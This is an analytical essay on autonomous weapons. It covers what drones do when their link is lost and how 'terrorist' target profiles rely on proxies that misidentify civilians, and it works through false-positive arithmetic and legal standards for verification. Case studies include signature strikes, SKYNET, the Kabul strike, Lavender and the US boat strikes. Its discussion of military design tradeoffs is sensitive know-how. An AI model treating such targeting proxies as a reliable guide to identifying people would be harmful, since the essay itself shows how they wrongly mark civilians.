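A drone that can recognise a lorry well enough to finish an attack needs comparatively little change to search for lorries by itself. A commander who has lost drones to jamming has a strong reason to make that change. Removing the antenna as well leaves nothing to jam and no transmission for defenders to detect, but the crew then cannot supervise the drone after take-off. Neither army had used AI drones at scale by June 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). In August 2026 Meduza reported that machine vision had been used at scale only to complete attacks on targets that operators had chosen.

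The user has to decide before launch what the weapon will do if the link fails. The table ranks four responses by how well the operator can foresee what happens next, from best to worst.

| Response to a lost link | What the operator can still foresee | What becomes uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The weapon will attack nothing | Whether it can find its way back |
| Self-destruct | The weapon will select no target | Where it explodes or falls |
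| Continue to the chosen target | Which target it will try to hit, and roughly when | Who has arrived there, and whether the target is still lawful |
| Search for a new target | The type of target, the area and the latest possible time | Which object it attacks, where, when and who is nearby |

The order of the first two can change. If the enemy is falsifying navigation signals, a drone that tries to return home may fly somewhere else with a live warhead, so destroying it over ground known to be empty is more predictable. Over a town, immediate self-destruction may be the worse choice.

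When a drone continues an attack after losing contact, how much the operator can foresee depends on how long ago anyone last saw the target. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds, and little will usually change in that time. If it loses contact 50 kilometres out, it flies for half an hour without contact, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a chosen target after losing the link, but according to Just Security, operators gave up control only for the final dive.

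The target may also change after the operator chooses it. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm launched at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm hunts them one by one, it is searching for targets rather than continuing the operator's attack, and it may attack tanks that were never part of the formation.

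A weapon encounters many more objects when it has to search for a target. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for ten minutes and scans a strip 500 metres wide covers about 8 square kilometres. If there are 2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, it encounters about 17 of them. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it has about a 16 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle if it encounters no real target first.

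The more predictable responses to a lost link tend to be less useful militarily, because a drone that returns or destroys itself achieves nothing. As a compromise, a commander could let the drone continue only if the link fails in the last minute of the attack, and have it abort otherwise. This would save many of the attacks that jamming interrupts late, and the operator's information would be no more than a minute old when the drone strikes.

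### The comparison nobody has published

Nobody has published error rates for comparable missions with and without a supervisor. The four cases without a confirmed operator became public because an enemy wanted to expose them, a manufacturer wanted to talk, or investigators were looking for smuggled arms. Nobody knows how many similar flights went unnoticed, so these cases, including the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

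The OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, reports that six of seven companies passed official Ukrainian tests of drones that find and strike moving targets by themselves. It gives no pass mark and no count of wrong attacks. It also reports that AI-guided drones have made strikes more frequent and effective. That does not show that wrong attacks are rare, because an army can hit more of its targets and more civilians at the same time.

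Even a complete list of attacks could mislead, because armies do not assign operators at random. Janes (2026) reports a Russian security source's claim that most Ukrainian drones striking inside Russia fly pre-set routes, while those sent after the most valuable targets stay under active control. Suppose supervision halves the rate of wrong attacks everywhere, from 1 to 0.5 per cent in open country and from 8 to 4 per cent in towns. If an army flies 900 of its 1,000 unsupervised missions over open country and 900 of its 1,000 supervised missions over towns, the unsupervised missions produce 17 wrong attacks and the supervised ones about 37. Anyone who compared only these totals would wrongly conclude that supervision increases wrong attacks.

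A fair comparison would need the same drone, software version and target category in similar surroundings, with a record for each mission of:

- whether the commander planned to supervise it, when the link failed and what the drone did next
- every object the software examined, including those it passed over
- each attack that an operator refused, and what the object turned out to be
- what the weapon hit and who was hurt, established by someone other than the unit that launched it.

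Researchers would have to group missions by whether the commander planned to supervise them, as well as by whether they were actually supervised. If 100 drones set out under supervision and 40 lose their link, moving those 40 into the unsupervised group makes supervision look better than it is. A commander deciding whether to launch drones under supervision needs to know the results of all 100.

There are probably enough missions to compare rates of wrong attacks. To distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 from 2 in 100 by conventional statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 attacks of each kind. At the upper figures Beskrestnov gave, Russia would launch that many V2Us in seven to eleven weeks. Finding out what each one hit is much harder, because the drone destroys itself and its recordings in the attack, often on ground the enemy holds.

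Armies that fielded drones in stages, as described earlier, could get part of the answer while operators were still in control. Each encounter would yield a human decision and a machine decision about the same object, so differences between towns and open country would not distort the comparison. But the recordings would come only from places where the link still worked, so they would leave out the heavy jamming that makes armies want drones that can attack without an operator.

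## Turning "terrorist" into a target description

An air-defence radar has to transmit to work, and the Harpy recognises it by its transmissions. People whom a government calls terrorists give off no such signal. The word refers to group membership, conduct or intent, and a sensor can record only some of the conduct. An engineer who wants a weapon to search for terrorists therefore has to build the target profile from proxies, measurable things the engineer expects to be more common among terrorists than among other people. A proxy might be a rifle, a stay at a certain compound, a night drive along a smuggling route, or a phone that often calls a known commander.

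### How far a proxy is from the target

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy confirms that its target is a working enemy radar by detecting enemy radar signals, the feature that defines this category of target. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb with image recognition, learns beforehand what a type of target looks like. A pilot normally assigns each bomb a target, but Sari considers a similar weapon that would search an area by itself for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. It would use learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones. These proxies are fairly good, because armies build self-propelled guns for fighting and hardly any civilian owns one.

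Proxies for people are much weaker, because two people can look the same and have opposite legal status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. The law lets soldiers attack the thief during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is to sell the weapons for personal gain, and a perfect recording of the theft would not show which aim the thief had.

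A weapon that searches for people can therefore make mistakes even when its sensor works perfectly. Better cameras would stop it from mistaking a mop for a rifle, but it could still mistake a farmer with a rifle for a fighter. Tests on a range mostly measure how well the software recognises rifles. To find out how often a person with a rifle is a fighter, testers would need to know who the fighters are, and would probably need to ask intelligence analysts. If the analysts had relied on the same phone records as the software, a high score would show only that the software agreed with the analysts.

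### Whom an army may lawfully attack

The proxies stand for legal categories, and "terrorist" is not one of them. In a war between states, an enemy may attack combatants, broadly the members of the armed forces other than medical and religious personnel, whether they are fighting or asleep. The law is less settled for a war against an armed group. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, people count as targetable members of such a group only if they have a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in the fighting. A gunman with such a role remains a lawful target between battles, while the group's cook, recruiter or accountant normally remains a civilian. The United States takes a wider view, under which belonging to the group can be enough.

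Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the same guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm one side's military operations or to hurt protected people or property. It must also cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side at the other's expense. That purpose lies in the design of the act, not the person's state of mind, and it distinguishes the two thefts.

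Nobody may attack a person who has surrendered, is a prisoner, or is too badly wounded or ill to fight.

| Person | When an attack is lawful | A possible proxy | Who else matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant | At any time, unless captured, surrendering or incapacitated | A uniform | Medics, chaplains, wounded soldiers |
| Member of an armed group with a continuous combat function | For as long as the role lasts, with the same exceptions | Regular visits to the group's base | Relatives, traders, cooks |
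| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Only during that participation | Digging beside a road at night | Farmers, repair crews |

Specialists disagree about whether a machine could recognise surrender. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, points out that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so attackers do not have to guess at unexpressed intentions. Machines can recognise a person who lays down a rifle and raises both hands, and Wood says some existing systems already do. The ICRC replies that the law prescribes no single sign. Some states regard a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk, and a sensor may not distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle from one about to raise it.

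Wood makes a good case about the clearest gestures, but his argument about the wounded is more troubling. He says attackers must spare anyone they should recognise as helpless, given the information they could reasonably have, so a fighter pilot has a lighter duty than a soldier in the same trench as the wounded person. By that reasoning, an attacker using a drone with a poor camera would have a lighter duty than one using a drone with a good camera. The separate duty to choose weapons that reduce harm would not fully solve this problem, because it protects civilians, not wounded soldiers.

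### What a terrorist designation changes

A government that designates a group as terrorist can usually freeze its money and prosecute its supporters. Whether designation also allows the government to kill the group's members came into dispute in 2025, when the United States began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs for designated groups. According to the Miami Herald, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that designation gave the administration "legal authorities to target them" that it would not have against ordinary criminals. The White House called the first strike fully consistent with the law of armed conflict.

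*Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025), a Military.com explainer, disagrees, saying that calling people terrorists or "narco-traffickers" does not change their legal status, which depends on objective facts. A Just Security analysis concludes that targeting the people on the boats had no legal basis under either human rights law, which it says applied, or the law of armed conflict, which it says did not. The critics have the better argument, because if a designation were enough, a government could make its own targets lawful by adding names to a list, and the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters would no longer restrain it.

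One government cannot change international law by coining a term, because that law rests on states' consent. *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles* (Kgomosotho, 2025) discusses counterterrorism terms such as "signature strikes", which are attacks on people whose behaviour fits a pattern, even if nobody knows their names.

Outside armed conflict the rule is much stricter. Human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life, as Sarah Yager, a former Pentagon adviser on human rights, told The Intercept (2025). A person's role in a group does not justify killing them. If the police could arrest a man who has planned a bombing, he is not a lawful target while he eats dinner at home. The ICRC (2026) considers it likely that autonomous weapons that target people are incompatible with this standard. An armed drone, for example, cannot arrest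 anyone. A target profile might include a raised gun, but the weapon would also have to detect that nothing short of killing would stop the threat.

The commander therefore has to decide whether there is an armed conflict before launch. No sensor can determine this, because it depends on how intense the violence is and how well organised the group is.

### Why most matches could be wrong

Suppose, generously, that engineers have found good proxies, and their system detects 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It searches a district of 100,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters and lawful targets. The system flags 90 fighters and 999 other people, so only about 8 per cent of the people it flags are fighters.

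With the same rates, a system that searches 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, flags 90 military vehicles and 9 civilian ones, so 91 per cent of its matches are correct. This share is higher only because real targets are more common, at one vehicle in 10 compared with one person in 1,000. The same arithmetic applied to the Patriot crews in Iraq, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

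A commander could easily miss this after reading in a test report that the system was "99 per cent accurate on civilians". That figure would be correct, but more than nine in ten attacks on flagged people would still kill a civilian.

The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but the national standards that Sari lists differ on how much doubt should prevent an attack. Norway requires that a target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Britain gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith, and its manual says that being a man of military age is not enough by itself. Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and the risk of a mistake. A match that is right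 8 per cent of the time would fail Norway's test, and a commander who knew the figure probably could not meet any of the other standards by relying on the match alone.

To raise the share of correct matches to 91 per cent, engineers would have to cut the number of wrongly flagged people from 999 to about 9, a false positive rate of about 1 in 11,000. Testers would need about 33,000 error-free encounters with known civilians to demonstrate that rate under the earlier 3/n rule.

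Combining proxies reduces false matches, but by much less when the proxies share the same errors. If the system also requires a match on another proxy with the same error rates, and the two proxies' errors are independent, 81 fighters and about 10 civilians match both, so 89 per cent of the matches are correct. But proxies for membership tend to overlap. A man who lives next to a fighters' compound will probably also share their road, shops and mobile-phone mast. If half of the wrongly flagged civilians match the other proxy as well, about 500 remain, and only 14 per cent of the matches are fighters.

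### Adding "associates"

Now suppose commanders widen the category from fighters to "fighters and their associates", and the system counts anyone who regularly phones or visits a fighter as an associate. If each fighter has 19 associates and no two fighters share any, the category grows from 100 people to 2,000. The table is based on the same error rates and the assumption that none of the associates is a lawful target.

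| What the system looks for | Number in the category | Number flagged | Flagged who fit the category | Flagged who are lawful targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles among 1,000 vehicles | 100 | 99 | 91% | 91% |
| Fighters among 100,000 people | 100 | 1,089 | 8% | 8% |
| Fighters and associates among the same people | 2,000 | 2,780 | 65% | 3% |

By its own measure, the system has improved from 8 per cent correct to 65 per cent. It still finds the same 90 fighters, but it now flags 2,690 other people, up from 999.

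The improvement would tempt an army for another reason. Phone records are good evidence that two people talk but poor evidence that either of them fights, so software is likely to apply the wider category, "associate", more reliably than the narrow one. An engineer whose job is to raise the score and who has no say in what the law allows would have good reason to prefer the wider category.

Some associates might be lawful targets. Wood notes that carrying supplies to combat units can amount to direct participation, so a driver who takes ammunition to the front may be a lawful target during the journey. But that depends on what the driver is doing, and the fighter's brother, landlord and doctor would match the profile just as well.

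### Verifying the actual target

The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Lawyers disagree about when anyone can verify a target that the weapon chooses after launch.

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues that the duty concerns the particular person or object that the weapon will hit. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not tell anyone whether the thing on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. He divides verification into four tasks:

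- gathering information about the possible target
- judging how reliable that information is
- deciding whether a target of that kind is lawful
- confirming that the thing about to be hit is the one to which all this applies.

A Harpy crew can decide before launch that enemy radars are lawful targets, and can set how close a match the weapon needs. But nobody can confirm that a particular radar is one of them until the weapon finds it. Sari concludes that users cannot fully meet the duty when they activate the weapon. The same is true of proportionality, because nobody can weigh the harm to people around a target without knowing which target it is.

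He sees three ways to deal with the judgements that remain. The weapon could send its information back to a person, which would slow the attack. It could make the judgements itself, although today's systems cannot judge proportionality. Or engineers could programme it to break off whenever civilians or civilian property might be at risk, which would severely limit its usefulness.

The ICRC wants the user to judge every possible strike when activating the weapon, because it holds that people cannot hand legal judgements to a machine. Sari replies that this is impossible, because there is not yet a target to verify. If only people may verify targets, and must do so before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC does not claim that.

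The ICRC's position is more workable than Sari's objection suggests when the surroundings are simple. If a navy knows that only enemy warships are in an area, confirming which ship the weapon has found adds little to the legal judgement, because the user has in effect already checked every possible target. In a town, the user cannot check everyone who might match a profile for fighters, so the objection is much stronger there.

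But his alternative doesn't make it easier to use such a weapon against terrorists. Sari's examples are radars and military vehicles, whose legal category people can settle beforehand, leaving the weapon to find them. The legal status of a civilian who may be taking part in the fighting depends on what the person is doing at that moment and why, so the weapon would have to determine that status as well as find the person.

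Sari also accepts that where people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine, the law requires them to do so, other things being equal. He makes an exception when human involvement would sacrifice too much military advantage, as it might against fast missiles. That exception seldom applies to an operator watching a house from a drone that can circle for hours.

The rules for human attackers already require checks on the individual. In a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" about a civilian's identity and activity before the army could attack them for taking part in hostilities. Norway's military manual requires soldiers who lose sight of a person to identify that person again. Under Danish and Norwegian guidance, being on an approved target list is not enough, because the information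 behind the listing has to be current when the attack takes place.

### The Pentagon's "specific target group"

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only a "specific target group" chosen by an operator, even if the weapon decides which member of the group to hit. Just Security quotes the Pentagon's examples: a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla of ships. The word "particular" suggests that "any armoured vehicle" or "any hostile soldier" would be too broad, but the directive does not specify how narrow a group has to be.

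Suppose the tank formation had ten tanks within one square kilometre when the operator selected it, and scattered during the 20 minutes the swarm took to arrive. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it started, an area of about 314 square kilometres. With 2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the swarm might have to search among about 630 of them instead of 2. At the same error rates as before, it would flag 9 tanks and about 6 civilian vehicles, so only 59 per cent of its matches would be correct, compared with almost all of them in the original square kilometre. Just Security calls it uncertain whether the operator's choice still covers such a search, and unclear how the commander who approved the first target would answer for an unlawful strike.

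The operator had identified the group by its location, which went out of date within minutes. A group of people is even easier to lose. "The six armed men who just left that building" identifies particular men only while somebody keeps watching them. Once they walk into a market and hide their rifles under their coats, a weapon that goes on searching has only a description that fits many of the other men there. "Members of the group in this valley" doesn't identify particular people even at the start, because nobody has picked out the members.

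The UN expert group's draft of June 2026 has a similar gap. Sari notes that its definition excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". If a government could count everyone on a terrorist list as a group of targets, its weapon might fall outside the definition while still using proxies to choose whom to kill. The word "specific" counts against that reading, but the draft does not define how specific a group must be.

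### Whether a narrower profile solves the problem

Wood suggests a narrower profile for wars where fighters dress like civilians. A weapon could treat everyone as a civilian and attack only people it detects using weapons against soldiers or protected people. This would largely avoid the question of membership, because people shooting at soldiers are usually taking a direct part in hostilities, whether or not they belong to an armed group. Wood adds that human soldiers also cannot tell fighters from civilians when nobody is fighting, and often have to hold their fire until somebody attacks.

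Carrying a gun would not be enough to identify someone as a terrorist, since many civilians carry guns in a country without a working government. The weapon would have to recognise how people use their guns and whom they aim at. A shopkeeper firing at looters may look like a fighter firing at a patrol if the camera does not show who is being shot at.

The narrower profile would miss most fighters. Wood acknowledges that lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by mobile phone and people who lay roadside bombs may all be lawful targets but are hard to detect. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 fighters in the district are visibly using weapons during the search, and that the narrower profile cuts the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000. The system flags 9 fighters and about 10 civilians. The number of civilians flagged falls from 999 to 10, but the system now misses 91 fighters instead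 of 10. Slightly more than half of its matches are still wrong, because the narrower profile reduces correct matches as well as mistakes.

Where the weapon searches matters more. If it operates only at the scene of a gun battle, where 30 of the 50 people present are firing at soldiers, it flags 27 of the 30. Even if confusion and smoke raise its false positive rate to 10 per cent, it flags only 2 of the other 20 people, so 93 per cent of its matches are correct. But soldiers can identify most of the same targets in such a battle, and the weapon does not help find fighters who are not shooting.

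Wood accepts that even a drone with a narrow target profile would kill some civilians by mistake. He imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A drone that looks for uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and perhaps three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. He argues that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone would be too, and that the attacker may even be obliged to use the drone because it does less harm.

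This argument is strong for a building that is itself a lawful target, including a headquarters that a terrorist group used in wartime. It does not apply to a search through a population. A district of 100,000 people is not a military objective and nobody could lawfully bomb it, so the drone's mistakes there would not replace the greater harm of a lawful bomb.

To stop the lookouts and bomb-layers, an army would have to find them another way, probably by having analysts investigate particular people and confirm what each one does. If an operator then sends a weapon after a person the analysts have identified, the weapon is semi-autonomous.

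## What loose target categories did in counterterrorism campaigns

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have killed people based on proxies such as phone records, a gathering of armed men or a route at sea. These strikes are evidence of what happens when people repeatedly apply a loose target category, often without learning whom they killed. Because people approved them, the strikes are not evidence of how a weapon behaves under full delegation.

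### Signature strikes in Pakistan

From 2004 the CIA used drones in Pakistan to kill named al-Qaeda leaders. In 2008 President George W. Bush's administration also allowed signature strikes on unnamed people who behaved as the agency expected militants to behave. CIA staff set the criteria, which were secret. The New York Times reported in May 2012 that some State Department officials thought the criteria were too lax. One official told the paper a joke about the CIA seeing three men doing jumping jacks and concluding that it had found a training camp. Sceptics pointed out that men loading fertiliser onto a lorry might be bombmakers or farmers.

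On 17 March 2011, missiles hit an open-air meeting in Datta Khel, North Waziristan, and killed about 40 people. Researchers from the law schools of Stanford and New York University concluded in 2012 that most were elders and other local men who had met to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. A few local Taliban also attended. An American official said at the time of the strike that the men were heavily armed, that some were clearly connected to al-Qaeda, and that all had behaved like militants. Behaving like a militant was the criterion for targeting them, so the official's last claim can't show that the criterion correctly identified militants.

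The same New York Times article reported that the government in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The Director of National Intelligence denied this in July 2016, when the government published its first totals. The government estimated that 473 strikes outside the main war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants, and acknowledged that outside organisations' estimates ranged from 200 to slightly more than 900. It did not list the dead strike by strike, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gap came from disagreement about the facts and how much from different definitions of a combatant.

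### SKYNET's courier scores

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that scored mobile-phone users in Pakistan on how closely they resembled al-Qaeda couriers. The program is known from slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015. Its data covered about 55 million phone users and included where they travelled, whom they called and how often they switched phones or SIM cards. According to a 2016 analysis in Ars Technica, the NSA trained the software on six of its seven known couriers, along with a large random sample of other users, and then checked whether it could find the seventh.

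The slides gave two false positive rates, 0.18 per cent for one version of the software and 0.008 per cent for the best, each at a setting that missed half of the couriers. Among 55 million people, those rates would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 false matches. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, the best version would find 500 of them, and about nine in ten of its matches would be wrong. Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights cases, doubted even the published rates, because there were so few known couriers and the NSA might have tested the software on records it also used to train it.

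One of the high scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, and the slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda. He denied it. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militants, and a reporter who travels to meet such people leaves phone records similar to a courier's.

The slides do not show that a score ever led to a strike, although the Ars Technica article suggested that the program might have led to thousands of innocent deaths. An agency looking for couriers may well prefer to follow them rather than kill them, as the CIA followed one to bin Laden's house. But Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", which makes a connection plausible but does not show that this program supplied the metadata. Zaidan sued, arguing that he was probably on the government's kill list. A federal judge dismissed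 his claim in 2018 because the link it alleged between SKYNET and that list was speculative.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US forces then received intelligence that the group was planning another attack and would use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Drone crews followed one for about eight hours. They saw it stop near a building they associated with Islamic State and pick up passengers and heavy containers.

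The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. He was giving colleagues lifts and taking water home. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the strike "righteous", and officials said a second explosion suggested the car had held a bomb. A New York Times investigation on 10 September showed who Ahmadi was, and a week later the Pentagon admitted its mistake.

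The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, reported in November that the crew had made errors in carrying out the strike, made worse by confirmation bias and poor communication, but he found no violation of the law. Once the crew believed they had the right car, they read each ordinary act as part of a plot, so eight hours of watching added much less evidence than it seemed to. He also found that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though he thought this was easy to miss in real time.

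Documents that The New York Times obtained in 2023 show that military analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike, and within about three hours had assessed that at least three children were dead. Milley's remark came three days later.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described a system called Lavender, citing six intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The system scored most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Its proxies included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. At its peak, early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

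The officers said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct, and that the army then approved wide use of the list. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names did not belong on it. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check could not detect that a militant had passed his phone to another man, such as his brother, though it could detect that he had passed it to his wife or sister.

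The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports of such quick approval. No outsider has been able to inspect the system, so the 10 per cent figure depends on the officers' account.

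Even if that figure is right, its meaning depends on who counted as a member. One source told +972 that the people who trained the system had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, such as civil defence workers. If the system marked a civil defence worker, that could then count as a correct match.

### The boat strikes

Since 2 September 2025 the US military has destroyed boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that it says carry drugs. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, count at least 249 dead and 81 vessels by 1 December 2026. People decide on each attack. Briceño (2026) reports in *What to know about US boat strikes as death toll grows* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that a legal officer rules on every strike.

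The criteria are classified, but members of Congress have disclosed parts of them. Representative Sara Jacobs said after a briefing in October 2025 that officials did not need to identify the people on board the boats. She said they only had to show a connection to a group on the administration's secret list or to an affiliate, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* (2025). The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties* adds that the connection could be "as much as three hops away".

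Senator Tim Kaine, who has seen the criteria, said in June 2026 that they do not include evidence of drugs on board. The Cipher Brief's *Rubio Lays Out Trump Administration's Iran Endgame* reports Rubio's answer that the criteria rely on multiple checks and more than one source, and that the military has called off some strikes because of doubt. At the same hearing, Senator Rand Paul cited Coast Guard statistics showing that about one in four suspected boats the Coast Guard stops has no drugs. If that rate applied to the 81 boats destroyed, about 20 carried none. The true number could be higher or lower, because nobody outside the government knows how the military's intelligence compares with the Coast Guard's.

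Knowing whether a boat carried drugs would not establish who was on board. A smuggler may carry a passenger who has nothing to do with the cargo, and a cartel member may sail home with an empty boat. Just Security has drawn up questions for Congress about the many points still undefined, such as whether talking to a listed group about selling its drugs is enough to make someone a target.

Official descriptions of the evidence vary. *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes on three alleged* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that Southern Command, which runs the campaign, announced in February 2026 that intelligence had "confirmed" drug trafficking and that three strikes had killed "eleven male narco-terrorists". The statement did not name them. An official quarterly report, quoted by Seapower, uses the weaker phrase "suspected of being affiliated" for the boats. The Pentagon's press secretary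 said in December 2025 that intelligence "absolutely confirms who these people are", but officials had told lawmakers a few weeks earlier that they did not necessarily know the identity of each person on board, according to Latin Times' *Attack on alleged drug vessel in the Caribbean (October 24)*. Intelligence might confirm a boat's connection to a group without identifying its crew, but the press secretary claimed that it identified the people too.

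In August 2026 Kaine wrote to President Trump that classified evidence suggested the strikes had killed people not involved in drug trafficking. He also thought the attacks went far beyond the government's own secret legal opinion. *‘They are murder victims’* (Blackburn, 2026) quotes the White House's reply that every strike had been against "designated narcoterrorists". Kaine has long opposed the campaign, but he has read documents that most of its critics have not.

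Relatives of Chad Joseph, 26, and Rishi Samaroo, 41, have sued over their deaths. The two men were returning to Trinidad from Venezuela in October 2025 when a missile killed them and four others. The relatives say in the lawsuit that the men had been working on farms and fishing boats, according to Truthout's *Rubio Dodges Accountability at Senate Hearing as Deadly Boat Strikes Continue* (2026). Ecuadorian fishermen who survived another strike have sued separately, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. The UN special rapporteur Ben Saul sees reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes could be crimes against humanity, according to Outlook India's *UN Expert Says US Strikes On Drug Boats Could Be Crimes Against*. The administration maintains that it is in an armed conflict with the cartels.

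### How categories widen

A campaign that starts with a list of leaders will eventually kill or lose track of most of them, but its drones, analysts and budget remain. In Pakistan, strikes rose from a handful in 2007 to more than 100 in 2010, after the CIA no longer needed to know a target's name. An Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that superiors constantly pressed staff to bring more targets. Other sources said that the number of people marked by the Lavender targeting system depended on where commanders set the cut-off score, and that commanders lowered it at times.

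A target category grows even faster when it includes associates. If each person adds 19 new contacts, one member of a listed group has 19 people within one hop, 380 within two and 7,239 within three. Real contacts overlap, so the true numbers would be smaller, but a three-hop rule could still link a single smuggler to much of a fishing town. The boat campaign presumably requires other evidence too, since its criteria include more than one check.

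The media scholars Jeremy Packer and Joshua Reeves think this growth is built into automated searches for enemies, and conclude that in such a system "enemies will always be found". Their chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), edited by Bächle and Bareis, describes how analysts go back through a known attacker's records for "weak signals", such as searches and posts, that might have given him away. The analysts then look for other people who leave the same traces. Each new suspect supplies more data and more traces to look for, so the system keeps finding places to intervene.

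Their chapter is mostly about surveillance at home and offers no figures on strikes. Strikes in Pakistan fell to a handful by 2016, which shows that a government can stop such a campaign and counts against the strongest reading of the chapter's argument. But a weaker version follows from arithmetic. In the district of 100,000 people described earlier, a system with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would still flag 1,000 people after the last fighter had left, so a commander who judged the threat by the number of matches would see almost no change.

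### Why errors leave no signal

A commander could correct a loose criterion by finding out how often it was wrong, but someone would have to establish who the dead were. If everyone killed is counted as a member of the target category unless proven innocent, most errors will never be recorded. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 100 people die and investigators clear one in ten of those who did not belong to the category.

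| Dead who did not belong to the category | Number later cleared | Error rate on record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1% |
| 40 | 4 | 4% |
| 80 | 8 | 8% |

In the last row, the army believes that 92 per cent of the dead were members, when only 20 per cent were. The recorded error rate rises as the targeting gets worse, but it may not if the strikes move to places that investigators cannot reach. If investigators clear only one in 40 of the 80 dead who were not members, the recorded error rate will be 2 per cent, and the army will think that its targeting has improved since the second row.

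Insiders have said that militaries in two campaigns classed people as enemies after killing them. Leaked military slides on an American operation in north-eastern Afghanistan, published by The Intercept in 2015, show that airstrikes killed more than 200 people in about a year, of whom 35 were the intended targets. According to the person who leaked them, the military labelled unidentified dead men "enemy killed in action" unless evidence emerged that they were something else. In Gaza, an Israeli intelligence source who had accompanied troops told the Guardian in 2025 that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". The Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that an Israeli military database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead that May, when Gaza's health ministry counted some 53,000 dead. The Israeli military disputed the figures. They cover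 the whole war and leave out any fighters the military had not identified by name, so they can't be used to judge how well Lavender worked.

Evidence from strikes at sea usually sinks. The Bulwark's *No Guns, No Drugs*, an opinion article by an Amnesty International official, reports that by June 2026 a consortium of journalists had named 19 victims of the boat strikes, three of them survivors. The strikes had killed at least 205 people by then, so more than nine in ten of the dead had not been publicly named. Survivors could say who had been on board, but IBTimes UK's *US Killed 221 in Drug Boat Strikes Despite Officials Not Always Knowing* reports that by August only three were known to have been recovered, and another 23 who had lived through a first strike were never found.

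Coast Guard crews board a suspected boat, search it and question the people on it, so they learn when a suspicion was wrong. The one-in-four figure exists only because of these checks. A missile strike based on the same suspicion destroys the evidence needed to check it. The Washington Examiner's *US military’s Operation Southern Spear has cost more than $640 million* reports that Southern Command told the Pentagon's inspector general it could not say publicly how it chooses between the two methods. Task & Purpose reports that the command also would not release its measures of effectiveness. The command may have good internal data, but outsiders cannot check it.

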